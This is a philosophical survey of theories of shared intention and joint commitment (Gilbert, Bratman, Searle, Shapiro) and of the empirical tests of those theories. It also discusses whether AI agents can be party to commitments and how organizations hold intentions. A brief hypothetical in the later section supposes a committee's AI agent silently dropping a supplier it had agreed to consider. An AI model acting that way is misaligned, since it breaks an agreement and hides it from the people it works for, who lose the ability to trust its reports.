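The phrase "as a body" is shorthand. People who are committed to intend or believe something as a body must together act as a single subject with that intention or belief would. For example, suppose Betty and Joe have a joint commitment to believe, as a body, that Joe is brilliant at mathematics. Betty must then not look amazed when he tells her that he is about to prove an important theorem, whatever she privately thinks.

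The joint commitment requires each party to promote its fulfilment as well as they can, together with the others. By default, Jane can't cancel her part of it by herself, because she didn't create it by herself. She and Tom can cancel the commitment together by agreeing to go home. But if Jane says "You decide where we go" and Tom says "Okay", he can then commit them both to a new destination, and some couples may have an understanding that either of them can call off a walk.

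Joint commitment also gives each party rights against the others. Jane has what Gilbert calls the standing to demand that Tom keep to the plan, and to rebuke him if he doesn't. This standing is different from the power to get one's way, since a robber with a gun can get your money but has no standing to demand it. Jane can also have the standing to make a demand without being justified in making it. For example, she has the standing to tell Tom to hurry up, but she would be wrong to do so just after he had sprained his ankle. The obligations that go with these rights are not moral ones. On Gilbert's view, two burglars who have agreed to meet at midnight owe it to each other to turn up, even though neither ought to.

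Gilbert's main argument for joint commitment starts from these rights. Every agreement gives the parties standing to demand that the others keep it, so something in the nature of an agreement must explain that standing. A rival explanation is that each party knows the others are relying on him, and that morality forbids him to let them down. Gilbert replies that reliance usually accompanies an agreement but isn't part of it, so it can't explain a right that comes with every agreement. This reply depends on the right coming with every agreement, including immoral and coerced ones, and many people will be less sure of that than she is.

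### Ned gives up on the hill

Gilbert holds that an account of shared intention has to pass three tests:

- The disjunction criterion: people can share an intention even if none of them has a matching intention of his or her own.
- The concurrence criterion: without some special understanding, nobody can change or cancel a shared intention unless the others concur.
- The obligation criterion: each party owes it to the others to act as the shared intention requires.

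She supports them with a story about two hikers, Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realizes the climb will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he says nothing yet. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go. Olive says that their intention is to hike to the top, and Gilbert thinks this is true. If so, Ned has lost his own intention without ending theirs. Gilbert thinks the same would hold if Olive had privately given up as well. And if Ned simply sat down halfway, Olive could ask him what he thought he was doing.

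Bratman answers that once Ned has changed his mind, he and Olive no longer share an intention to reach the top. Bratman can allow that Ned may still owe Olive an explanation, since on his account obligations often accompany a shared intention without being part of it.

Smith argues that the two theories require much the same of partners, who must find a way to work together, persist when things get difficult and help each other. They differ in how a partner can withdraw. Smith compares a joint commitment to the state of having promised, which consists of a past act, the promise, and the fact that nobody has yet fulfilled or cancelled it. Such a state affects what people do only through their memories and beliefs about it. If Ned forgot the plan completely, he would still be committed to it, just as someone who forgets a promise has still made it.

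### Does the commitment belong to individuals?

Whether Gilbert is an individualist depends partly on which feature of joint commitment one looks at. Neither Jane nor Tom can cancel their joint commitment alone, whereas each could cancel a personal decision, so the commitment can't just be their two decisions added together. Gilbert therefore sets aside the singularist assumption. She used to go further. Smith quotes her describing plural subjects in 1989 as "unified, complex entities", and writing in 2006 that jointly committed people form "a supra-individual unit".

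On the other reading, a joint commitment involves only individuals. It exists only because particular people expressed their readiness, it constrains only them, and it ends when they agree to end it. Smith reports that Bratman cites correspondence in which Gilbert seems to withdraw the idea of a supra-individual unit. By 2015 Gilbert was explaining that a plural subject, in her sense, involves no new centre of consciousness. Smith adds that an ordinary agreement is enough to produce a joint commitment, so it is unfair to treat the idea as more exotic than Bratman's.

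The second reading better reflects her present view, and it makes her an individualist in the broad sense of holding that collective intentions exist in or through the minds of participants. But the disjunction criterion fits even that definition only loosely. If Ned and Olive have both privately given up, neither intends to reach the top, and their shared intention exists through their minds only in the sense that they once made a commitment and haven't cancelled it together.

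### Saboteurs and shoppers

Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, offer two counterexamples. In one, a government at war asks for volunteers to build an important bridge. The volunteers are all conscientious objectors, unknown to the government and to one another. They publicly agree to build the bridge as a team, but each secretly intends only to look busy. One loses crucial equipment, another mixes the concrete wrongly, and they never finish. Kopec and Miller find it obvious that the volunteers don't share an intention to build the bridge. Yet the volunteers openly expressed readiness to each other, so Gilbert seems forced to say that they are jointly committed to building it.

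Gilbert could reply that the volunteers weren't ready, since she requires each party to be ready as well as to express readiness. Kopec and Miller answer by revising the case so that the volunteers begin sincerely and turn to sabotage only when they learn that their government is fighting an unjust war. The revised case is less effective because it repeats the hill example with more people, and anyone who accepts Gilbert's judgement about Ned and Olive will accept the same judgement here.

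Kopec and Miller also ask why personal intentions should matter so much when people make a commitment and so little afterwards. That combination isn't as odd as they suggest, since a marriage requires real consent at the ceremony and a later change of heart doesn't dissolve it. But if joint commitment requires real readiness, a con man who says "Yes, let's" without meaning it is not a party, and his victim has only a moral complaint against him. Gilbert therefore has to choose between letting outward expression suffice, which makes the saboteurs jointly committed, and requiring real readiness, which leaves the con man uncommitted. The same choice determines whether an AI agent could become a party just by saying "agreed".

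The other counterexample concerns two strangers in a grocery store. The manager offers each of them a $500 gift certificate if they can bring four sundae ingredients to a particular checkout within twenty seconds. Two ingredients are on each side of the store. The starting buzzer sounds before they can talk, and each runs to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same. They succeed, and Kopec and Miller say that the strangers acted together and so shared an intention. But if one of them had abandoned the task to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, so they had no joint commitment.

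Gilbert has a good reply: the shoppers exchange glances, and a glance was enough to commit Jake and Kirsten to a trip to London. Kopec and Miller would say that irritation at a deserter might be understandable without being justified, and they point out that it seems even less justified if the prize is only congratulations over the loudspeaker. Their verdict is convincing if the deserter walks off when the buzzer sounds, but less so if she has looked back, seen the stranger running because of her, and then stops to shop.

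### Asking people who aren't philosophers

In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) tested whether other people share Gilbert's judgements. They gave each online participant one version of a story. In one version of the hill story, Ned and Olive are climbing to the top. In another, both have secretly decided to stop half way. In a third, they never had a joint plan and Olive keeps running into Ned on the path. In every version, Olive tells Pam that "our intention" is to hike to the top. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that her statement was accurate, that Ned and Olive had a commitment to go to the top, and that they had an obligation to do so.

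A second experiment replaced "Our intention is to hike" with the more natural "We will walk". A third used a tennis match because, unlike a hike, it can't continue with only one person. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

| | Plan unchanged | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention" (92 people): statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
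| Hill, "our intention": they have a commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hill, "we will" (91 people): statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": they have a commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis (63 people): statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Tennis: they have a commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | not tested |

If most people agreed with Gilbert, the first two columns would match and the third would be lower. In the hiking scenario, people instead rated hikers who had secretly given up much like hikers who had never had a joint plan. (The paper's results section reports the gap between 2.43 and 2.86 in the first row as significant, but its discussion says there was no such difference. The small reported effect size fits the discussion better.) The tennis results fit Gilbert's view better. The small drop in how accurate people found the statement wasn't significant,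 though the drop in commitment ratings was. Ratings of obligation hardly varied between versions in any of the experiments, perhaps because "obligation" sounds too heavy for a walk.

Gilbert can't easily dismiss these results as amateur opinion, because her theory says that the parties to a shared intention *understand* that they have these obligations, as part of what sharing an intention is. However, the experiments changed her story. In Gilbert's version, Olive still means to reach the top and speaks sincerely. In the experiments, Olive has given up too, so participants may have rated her statement lower because she was misleading Pam. Michael and Butterfill themselves point out that Gilbert might be wrong about two people who both quit in secret but right that one person can't cancel the commitment alone. The results count mainly against the disjunction criterion.

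Experiments by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar, which Michael and Butterfill describe, also provide some evidence on the concurrence criterion. Participants thought that someone leaving a joint action should notify the partner but didn't have to ask permission. Guido Löhr objected that the questions used "should" for notifying and "have to" for asking permission, and people agree more readily that they should do something than that they have to. If the result holds up, people expect of their partners roughly what Tambe's software required of its simulated helicopter pilots, who could drop a goal they found to be pointless as long as they told the team.

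### Two firms that build creatures

Gilbert replies to Bratman with a story of her own. A customer called Dee wants human-like creatures who will carry a heavy table up her steps, play string quartets and play together nicely in their free time. Two firms bid for the work. The Bratman firm offers creatures who each keep their intention only as long as the others keep theirs. Dee objects that if one creature finds something better to do and changes its mind, the whole activity collapses. The firm offers to add a moral sense but can't guarantee the results, since a creature might become a follower of Ayn Rand and think itself free to leave whenever it liked.

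The Gilbert firm gives its creatures the ability to understand and make joint commitments. They know that they can't withdraw alone, and that a creature who lets the others down is open to their demands and rebukes. Dee worries that they will be miserable, but she signs with the firm after it assures her that rebukes are optional and that a creature who falls behind is more likely to get help, which the others owe it.

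The story makes a good case that joint commitment would be useful. It doesn't show that human shared intentions consist of it, because people may cooperate in the less reliable way that Bratman describes. It also assumes that the creatures will heed their commitments. An obligation doesn't physically prevent anyone from leaving, so the Gilbert firm must have built in some motive to respect it. The Bratman firm could presumably have built in extra loyalty too.

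Dee's creatures are manufactured, and their owner decides which joint commitments they make, but Gilbert doesn't treat either fact as a reason to deny that their commitments are real. So on her account, an AI system that a company built and directs can still be party to a joint commitment, as long as it has what the second firm supplied.

### Can the agent be ready to commit?

Suppose Ana, Ben and their committee's AI agent are choosing a supplier. On Monday, Ana proposes that they wait until Friday for all the offers and then sign with the cheapest supplier. Ben says yes, and the agent writes "Agreed". If outward expression were enough for a joint commitment, the agent would be a party, but so would a website that displays "Agreed" when someone ticks a box. If Gilbert requires more than the expression, as she does in reply to the saboteurs, the agent must actually be ready to commit itself,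 and so must have something like a will.

Michael and Salice discuss an objection they call "But robots can't commit!" It holds that committing oneself means resisting tempting alternatives later, and a robot can't resist the option that its program values most. If the program makes it value keeping commitments most, the robot seems to keep them because of the program and not because it has committed itself. This dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because Ana's parents may have brought her up to keep her word, and she still keeps it because she gave it. The important question is whether the agent turns down Wednesday's tempting offer because of the earlier agreement. Michael and Salice don't try to settle whether robots can really commit themselves.

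The philosopher Raul Hakli takes a firmer position in *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), a symposium at the Collective Intentionality Conference. He argues that robots aren't autonomous agents in the sense that makes someone a person or fit to be held responsible. Strictly speaking, then, they aren't proper subjects of commitments or obligations, although engineers can program them to behave as if they were. He suggests taking a "social stance" towards robots, which means treating them as partners because doing so is useful. Someone who already thinks an artificial system could be responsible won't accept his starting point, but he identifies the right issue, because the parties to Gilbert's joint commitment have to answer to one another.

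### Following a norm and answering to it

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, draws a closely relevant distinction between norm-sensitivity and norm-responsibility. A system is norm-sensitive if it tracks norms and adjusts when it violates them. An agent is norm-responsible if it recognizes that norms bind *it*, treats what it says as its own commitments and can be held accountable for them. Leighton argues that large language models are highly norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible at all.

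If a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it apologizes and corrects itself. Leighton explains that it does so because people who rated its answers during training preferred answers that admitted mistakes. In a new conversation, it may repeat the mistake. The correction changed what the chatbot wrote next but didn't commit it to getting the answer right in future. A model's statements can function as commitments in a conversation, since others can rely on them and draw conclusions from them, but Leighton thinks the commitments belong to the people involved. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to reach a similar conclusion, that chatbots adapt to what users write, but not by reflecting on their own conduct and reorienting it.

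Giving a model a memory, or having it write out its reasoning before it answers, doesn't change Leighton's conclusion. To be answerable, a system would have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it does later, and take responsibility for any conflict by defending, revising or retracting what it said. A current model may conclude that an action is right, then that it is wrong when someone frames the question differently, without any pressure to reconcile the two. It can retrieve Monday's "Agreed" from a file on Wednesday, but Leighton doesn't think that is enough to make the statement its own.

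Leighton says both that the argument concerns current systems and that the gap isn't an engineering deficiency that better training will overcome. These claims are in tension. The distinction between tracking a norm and answering to it may well be conceptual, but that doesn't show which of the two a future system will do. Some of Leighton's requirements also concern behaviour. An agent might find Monday's agreement in its records, notice that a new instruction conflicts with it, tell Ben that it had agreed to wait until Friday, and ask him to release it from the agreement. That looks like taking responsibility for a conflict. Leighton could say that the agent is still only tracking norms, because it isn't conscious of itself as the one who agreed. But then the case against the agent depends entirely on self-consciousness, and the disagreement is much the same as the one over Searle's Chinese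 room.

Current AI agents behave less consistently than that imagined agent, so they probably aren't parties to joint commitments. Hakli's and Leighton's arguments support this conclusion better than they support any general claim about machines.

### A reliable agent may owe nothing

The agents in the wood-and-stone game often broke their agreements. On Bratman's account, this is evidence that they didn't share an intention. On Gilbert's account, it is much weaker evidence, because only someone who has a commitment can break it. A friend who keeps forgetting to repay you still owes you the money. Reliability is also not enough for a commitment, since a lift can work perfectly for thirty years without owing its passengers anything.

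Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the difference in terms of two kinds of expectation. Descriptive expectations are based on reliability, as when you expect a friend to order a beer because she always does. If she orders something else, you are surprised but not bothered. Normative expectations are based on obligation, as when you expect a friend to give up his seat on the subway to an older person. If he doesn't, you feel entitled to blame him.

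Ana can test how reliable the agent is by counting how often it sends orders on time, but this count can't show that it owes her the orders. If it sends one late, she can lower her estimate of its reliability and look for the fault. That is a sensible response when a descriptive expectation fails. If she thinks the agent has let her down, she has a normative expectation, though that expectation may be mistaken.

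Fernandez Castro and colleagues want robots to handle both kinds of expectation. Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round a space museum from 2002 to 2005, much as one of Gilbert's walkers accompanies the other. Rackham's software recorded commitments at the start of a tour, when the robot announced where it was going and the visitor agreed to come, but made little use of them during the tour. The researchers propose a fuller scheme, which they hadn't yet built. If the visitor stopped following, the robot would stop, look back and wait, then go over to ask whether everything was all right. If the robot went too fast and the visitor called "Wait for me!", it would recognize the complaint, apologize and slow down.

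A robot like this would do almost everything that Tom does on the walk. Engineers would have good reason to build it, because visitors would know what to expect and could resume the tour after an interruption. But the engineers could build it without settling whether a visitor who wanders off to look at a rocket wrongs the robot.

### Who is entitled to complain?

On Gilbert's account, the agent can demand the price list from Ben only if he owes it *to the agent*. Writing to him, "You said you would send the price list by noon", is not enough, since an automatic reminder in his calendar could contain the same words. If Ben owes the list only to Ana, the agent is just passing on her complaint.

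Parties to a joint commitment owe it to each other to do their parts, so if the agent owes Ana its help, she owes it hers too. Anyone who is certain that Ana could never owe the agent anything should therefore conclude that they aren't jointly committed, however well the agent behaves. Gilbert can make the mutual obligation easier to accept, because on her account it isn't moral, so Ana could owe the agent help even if it had no feelings to hurt. But then it is hard to say what the obligation to the agent adds. When Ana fails to do what she owes Ben, he can resent it, forgive her or release her from the obligation. If the agent can do none of these things, its standing to complain lets it do little more than remind her of her part.

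A weaker objection is that Ana and Ben would need a program's consent before they could stop looking for a supplier, which also sounds wrong. But Gilbert allows for prior understandings that let some of the parties cancel for everyone, and any sensible company would insist on one. The program could then still be a party until Ana or Ben called off the search.

### Feeling committed to a robot

People often feel that a commitment exists even when they would deny that it does. In one of Michael and Salice's examples, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog Woofer runs over to play. Sam didn't want to play fetch but now feels that he ought to. In another, Frank is relying on his phone for the address of a party, the battery dies, and he gets angry as though the phone had betrayed him. Michael and Salice call this a *sense* of commitment and distinguish it from commitment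 in the strict sense, which requires one agent to give an assurance and the other to acknowledge it.

A sense of commitment to a robot could be useful even if it is inaccurate. *Feeling Committed to a Robot* suggests that it may make people more patient when the robot isn't working smoothly, more vigilant when it works so smoothly that they get bored, and more willing to put effort into teaching it. In *Spatiotemporal Coordination Supports a Sense of Commitment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Vignolo, Sciutti and colleagues tested whether closer coordination with a robot produces this feeling. Overall, it made no clear difference, but people who *perceived* more coordination reported feeling more committed. Close coordination also raised the sense of commitment in most participants, though not in those least inclined beforehand to feel close to the robot.

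Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, are more optimistic about commitments with robots than Hakli is. They discuss five problems roboticists could face in implementing commitments and propose solutions. They add that joint commitments raise further difficulties, because the idea of a joint commitment involves a group, and people would have to identify with a group that included a robot. The results of Vignolo and colleagues suggest that some people would do this much more readily than others.

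On Gilbert's account, joint commitment doesn't depend on warm feelings, so Tom and Jane could be jointly committed to walk to the river while disliking each other. As with Searle's we-intentions, Ana can't supply the agent's side herself. If she is ready to commit herself and the agent can't be, they have no joint commitment, just as asking "Shall we dance?" doesn't create one if the other person never answers.

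### What Ana and Ben would owe, and to whom

Suppose a software firm owns the committee's agent and rents it to the company. On Monday the agent agrees to wait for every offer, but on Wednesday it drops one supplier from the list without telling anyone.

If the agent is a party to Monday's commitment, Ana and Ben can properly rebuke the agent itself, not just report a fault. They also owe it something. If Ben secretly signs with his favourite supplier on Thursday, he lets down the agent as well as Ana. Even if the committee's rules allow Ana to cancel the search, she can't get the agent's *consent* by editing its instructions so that it writes "I agree to stop", just as she couldn't get Ben's vote by hypnotizing him into nodding.

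They would also need to know what had made the commitment. It might be the model, which could be serving thousands of other customers at once, or this running copy of it, or the copy together with its records. By Smith's comparison with promising, if the same agent started on Tuesday with an empty memory, it would still be bound by what it had agreed on Monday, though it couldn't act on the agreement unless somebody told it. But if the firm replaced the model overnight, the comparison wouldn't settle whether the new model had inherited the commitment or the party to it had ceased to exist.

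If only the firm is a party, the agent's "Agreed" expresses the firm's readiness, as a signature on a letter would. But probably nobody at the firm knows what the agent agreed to on Monday, so the commitment to wait until Friday can't be common knowledge between the firm and the committee. They can have an earlier, more general commitment that the firm will honor whatever the agent agrees to, within limits. Jane gave Tom a similar power when she let him decide where they would walk. Ana's complaint about the missing supplier then goes to the firm, which owes her an explanation. She and Ben owe the firm whatever they agreed to do in return, and they can switch the agent off without breaking any commitment to the agent.

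*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues against treating a chatbot as someone's proxy, because a promise commits one party to another and the proxy account leaves no one as the promisor. Responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Leighton instead assigns it to developers, the organizations that deploy their systems, and users, and warns that they may escape it if people mistake a system that follows norms for one that is accountable to those norms. The arrangement with the firm provides a promisor only if the firm has actually agreed to stand behind what the agent says. If its contract disclaims everything the agent agrees to, Ana and Ben are jointly committed only to each other. In that case the missing supplier is the result of a faulty tool, and if Ben had set the agent up and promised to check its list, he owes Ana the explanation.

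## How do the three accounts explain organizations?

The company that employs Ana and Ben also has drivers, accountants and a warehouse in another town. Most of its staff have never met, and many would leave for better pay. Yet it can be true that the company intends to open a second warehouse. On an individualist theory, that intention has to exist in or through the minds of people like these employees.

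*Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) explains why accounts designed for cases like two people painting a house together can't be applied unchanged to large organizations. In a large organization, some people have authority over others, some don't care whether the organization succeeds, and most don't know one another. Shapiro takes Bratman's account as the best available and tests it against each of these facts.

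### A captain, two painters and a party

Shapiro thinks Bratman's account can accommodate authority with small changes. In his example, some friends who sailed together couldn't coordinate in storms and lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine, so they appoint one of themselves captain for their next trip, from New York to Nova Scotia. They are surely still sailing together. The captain also still intends that everyone's subplans mesh, as Bratman requires, since she would be in trouble if she planned to dock in Maine and the crew planned to sail on. The only difference is that she can now also make them mesh by giving orders.

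As Shapiro first defines it, the captain has authority over a sailor if she intends him to adopt her orders as his subplans and adjust his other plans to fit, he intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge. A sailor who submits in this way and then ignores an order is irrational, because he is acting against his own intention. But he may have had no good reason to submit, and disobeying may not be wrong, since bank robbers can submit to a leader in the same way.

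Indifference is harder to accommodate on Bratman's account. Abel wants his house painted and offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't mind, because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or tried to change Charlie's mind. So he never had the intention that Bratman's account requires. But Shapiro thinks that if Charlie stays after all and they finish, they have intentionally painted the house together.

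Baker and Charlie are alienated participants: they knowingly play their parts in a joint activity without being committed to its success. Shapiro is criticizing an earlier version of Bratman's account, which treated the conditions as necessary too. Bratman now claims only that they are sufficient, so he needn't deny that Baker and Charlie act together. It's also debatable whether they do, since they look less like partners than like two people separately carrying out Abel's intention. And whether indifferent workers share an intention can depend on how their employer pays them. Shapiro grants that if Abel paid only for a finished house, Baker and Charlie would have reason to intend that they finish it, however much they disliked him.

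Suppose that Abel, Baker and Charlie want to throw a party that any two of them could manage. Abel knows that the others would go ahead without him, so his intention doesn't seem to settle whether there will be a party. Bratman required the participants' intentions to depend on each other, and here they don't. He could answer that without Abel it would be a different activity, a party given by two people instead of three. Shapiro accepts that this answer may work for a few friends, but it won't work for a company like Microsoft, because an employee's intentions can't depend on those of a colleague she has never heard of.

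Shapiro's own solution replaces shared intentions with shared plans. A large group shares a plan if most members accept it and someone designed it at least partly so that they could do something by following it. To accept the plan, a member must be committed to doing her part and to letting the others do theirs. The members must also settle their conflicts openly and peacefully. Nobody has to intend the overall result. Shapiro imagines asking his two children to pick up their toys. Each does so only to please him and hopes the other won't. Shapiro only hopes they will comply, so nobody intends that they tidy the room, but he thinks they tidy it together.

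That verdict is hard to accept, because two children competing for a parent's approval are more like the people running from the rain than like the dancers. Shapiro himself says that members of a very large group "participate" in an activity rather than work together. The masons who laid the first foundations of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine in the nineteenth century took part in the same project as masons a century later, though the two groups never met. Such a project clearly has some unity, but it may not be the kind that interested Searle, Bratman and Gilbert when they wrote about pairs.

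### Searle on what counts as what

Searle explains organizations by what their members recognize rather than what they aim at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, he thinks people create institutions by collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper from the right printing press (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Searle calls such rules constitutive because they create the activity they govern. Nobody could play chess before it had rules, whereas people could drive before there were traffic laws.

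A status function is a function that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively recognize it as having a certain status. Unlike a screwdriver, which can turn screws because of its shape, a banknote needs this recognition to serve as payment. Its shape isn't enough, since an excellent forgery has the same one. The statuses that people hold in organizations come with deontic powers, meaning rights, duties, permissions and authority. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon has the right to perform certain operations and charge for them, and a duty not to perform operations outside her accreditation, such as brain surgery.

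At Ana and Ben's company, Ben's signature on an order form (X) might count as the company's agreement to buy (Y) for orders under £50,000 (C). Ben has this power because he counts as a manager. He counts as a manager because the directors appointed him, and they count as directors because the shareholders elected them. Statuses can depend on other statuses in this way, so a few widely accepted rules can support a large organization. The supplier's staff need only recognize that Ben's signature has the right status, without knowing him or sharing any goal with him.

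Searle first explained collective intentionality through cooperation, as with the two cooks making a sauce. But it would be odd to say that a whole company, let alone everyone who uses dollars, cooperates like that. In *Making the Social World* (2010) he separated cooperation from mere collective recognition. When you buy bread, you and the baker cooperate in the sale. For your money to be money, though, you and everyone else need only recognize it as money, which people can do grudgingly or because they see no alternative. This account also fits alienated members well, since an employee who despises the company may still recognize that her manager can approve her holiday.

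However, the part of Searle's theory that best explains organizations relies least on we-intentions, the idea that made his account of collective intentions distinctive. He allows that collective recognition can consist of each person's own recognition plus mutual knowledge that the others recognize the same thing, whereas he had insisted that individual attitudes and mutual beliefs weren't enough for cooperation.

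Some critics doubt that money needs any special act of recognition. If people use squirrel pelts as a medium of exchange, the pelts are money, and saying that everyone *counts* them as money seems to add nothing. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues more generally that ordinary rules, and people's reasons for following them, are enough for institutions. On his view, "this counts as money" is just shorthand for rules such as "use this in exchange for goods". If Guala is right, Searle's formula is useful for describing organizations but doesn't identify a special kind of rule behind them.

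The surgeon example also invites the objection that surgery consists of cutting and stitching bodies, which a skilled person could do without accreditation. A surgeon might even spend her career transplanting hearts in a country where transplants are illegal. Searle can fairly reply that she has the skill but not the deontic powers, and that his theory is about this difference. But he still has to explain why surgeons should have those powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the reason is partly that patients need surgery, and not only that a community accepts the powers. Needs matter less for Ben's £50,000 limit, which the company could have set at £40,000 without neglecting anyone's needs.

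### Bratman on rules about rules

Roth (2023), in *Michael E. Bratman, Shared and Institutional Agency*, contrasts Searle's approach, which applies ideas about small groups directly to money, borders and corporations, with Bratman's more gradual one. Bratman (2022), in *Shared and Institutional Agency*, adds social rules to his account of shared intention and then uses those rules to explain organizations.

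Bratman takes the idea of a social rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Where a group has a social rule, its members behave in a regular way, treat the pattern as a standard, and criticize themselves and others for departing from it. Bratman explains this attitude as a shared policy, which is like a shared intention but covers a range of occasions. You and I might share an intention to walk to the river today, or a policy of walking there every Sunday.

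It isn't plausible that everyone subject to a company's rules shares a policy of following them, so Bratman distinguishes a rule's kernel from its penumbra. People in the kernel share the policy and intend that the others comply. People in the penumbra comply for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs. A driver who fills in his mileage form only to get paid is in the penumbra of the rule about mileage forms. Bratman can therefore account for alienated participants without claiming they share the company's intentions.

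Some social rules are procedural. They tell people how to settle questions, and some also give certain people the authority to settle them. Bratman holds that an organized institution is a web of such rules, some of which resolve conflicts between the results of others. Suppose the company's rule is that the purchasing committee scores each supplier for price, speed and quality, and the supplier with the highest total gets the contract. Ana hopes Xavier's firm will win and Ben hopes Yolanda's will, but Zoe's gets the highest total.

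The accounts department now sets aside money to pay Zoe, the warehouse clears space for her pallets, and the company turns down other offers. The result functions as an intention because it leads the company to take steps towards the purchase and rules out incompatible options. According to Bratman, the company therefore intends to buy from Zoe. Nobody else has to intend this. The accountant may intend only to set aside the money, and the warehouse manager only to clear the shelves. Bratman (2021) says explicitly in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* that an institution's intention doesn't require a corresponding shared intention.

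However, the rule must influence people. If Ana and Ben calculated the totals and everyone then ignored those totals, the company wouldn't intend to buy from Zoe, even if it did according to the rulebook. Bratman also requires that the result be consistent with the institution's other decisions, or that an authorized procedure resolve any conflict.

For small groups, Bratman relied on Davidson's requirement that an intention come with many other attitudes that fit with it, but he drops that requirement for institutions. Roth doubts that playing the role of an intention is enough to be one. He argues that a role may distinguish intentions from beliefs within a person's mind, but that something in a community isn't a mental state just because it plays a similar role. Bratman can answer that institutional intentions are a distinct kind of intention, and that they do have a background of other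 attitudes, spread across the people involved. The company would then have far less of a mind than the word "intends" might suggest.

### Departments without a common intention

Roth emphasizes that Bratman's institutions are modular. The members of the purchasing committee may share an intention, and so may the drivers who plan the delivery routes, without the whole company sharing one. Even the most general procedural rules need only a kernel of people who share the policy of following them. If that kernel is the board of directors, the board is one more module, and everyone else is in the penumbra of the rules.

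If so, Roth asks, why keep shared intention in the theory at all? People in the penumbra also criticize one another and demand compliance, but for strategic reasons. If those reasons can explain so much of what happens in a company, they might also explain what happens in the kernel, which would make the theory simpler. Bratman could reply that people in the penumbra have nothing to adapt to unless somebody treats the rules as a standard. This is a good reason to keep people who are committed to the rules in the theory, but it doesn't show that their commitment must be a shared intention.

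Roth also questions Bratman's explanation of how institutions last. Suppose Ana and Ben's predecessors adopted the scoring rule and have since retired. On Bratman's view, the rule can persist because a later group, linked to the earlier one, has similar policies. But Ana has never shared an intention with her predecessors, so the norms that require partners to coordinate their plans don't connect her to them. Roth suggests that on this view, new members are *coping with* the institution they find rather than participating in the old one, though he allows that this may be realistic.

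### Why did the company do it?

Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, accepts that institutions can have intentions and beliefs, but argues that Bratman hasn't explained enough about them for us to praise or blame institutions properly. Two firms may adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers. Only the first deserves praise for helping the environment, so we need to know each firm's reason to tell them apart.

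Bratman says an institution may have no reason of its own for what it intends to do. He imagines a company that supplies medical goods and decides to send some to a certain country. Some members want to relieve suffering, others want to keep promises to donors, and others think the law requires it. The company can intend to send the supplies without taking a position on which of these is its reason. It can also use its procedures to build a purpose into the decision, for example by resolving to send the supplies *in order to* relieve suffering.

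Brown replies that an official purpose may not be the real one. An oil company might officially resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta to protect the birds, and make sure the birds benefit because green investors will check, but do all this only for profit. An official purpose isn't necessary either, because a firm that has often accepted lower profits for the sake of the environment may adopt a green policy for that reason without writing the reason down.

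If we look to the members' reasons instead, and say that a company acts for whatever reason enough of its members have, it's hard to explain why 70% should be enough and not 71%. Brown also cites a case in which sixty museum guards all believe that one of them is planning a theft. Twenty have good evidence against Albert, twenty against Bernard and twenty against Cecil. The guards as a group seem justified in their belief, though there is no one reason for it that most of them share.

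Bratman faces a similar problem about belief. He says that an institution accepts a claim when its procedures favour that claim, and believes it when this acceptance is closely tied to evidence. An oil company that accepted a convenient claim about climate change because of its profits wouldn't thereby believe it. The problem is to say what counts as the company's evidence. It can't be whatever the company feeds into its procedures, since the company might exclude sound climate science and include fringe theories. It also can't be everything that any member knows. Brown describes a university department in which one member has sexually harassed another and nobody else has any sign of it. The department has excellent complaints procedures, but the victim has decided to deal with the matter in her own way. It seems wrong to say that the department has evidence of the harassment and is doing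 nothing about it.

Bratman has a partial answer to the problem about reasons. Brown distinguishes the two green firms by their track records, which consist largely of what people did and what their procedures produced. We can also ask what those procedures would have produced if the green policy had lost money. Bratman can appeal to such facts, even if he hasn't developed them into a theory of reasons. His difficulty with evidence is more serious, because his definition of institutional belief depends on an account of institutional evidence that he doesn't give. Brown concludes that we should explore theories that attribute plans directly to institutions, without building them from individual and shared plans. But such a theory would also need an account of a company's evidence, so adopting it wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

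Hindriks (2023), in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, instead finds it plausible to read Bratman as a holist about what exists, because Bratman's institutions are agents in their own right, although their building blocks are individualistic. Bratman isn't a holist about minds, since he gives these agents only a limited range of mental states. Hindriks adds that if institutions really can act for no reason, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so. The medical company could then settle on a reason so that others could hold it to account. On this reading, Bratman is still an individualist in the broad sense, because a company's intentions exist only through the minds of the people who maintain and follow its rules.

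### Gilbert on letting someone decide for us

When Jane says "You decide where we go" and Tom agrees, his later choice of the river commits them both. Gilbert extends this idea to organizations. People can be jointly committed to accept as a body whatever a certain person or committee decides on their behalf. If the founders of a company are jointly committed to accept a board's decisions in this way, and the board decides to open a second warehouse, all the founders are committed to opening it. That includes a founder who is on holiday and hasn't heard about the decision, and one who thinks it's a mistake.

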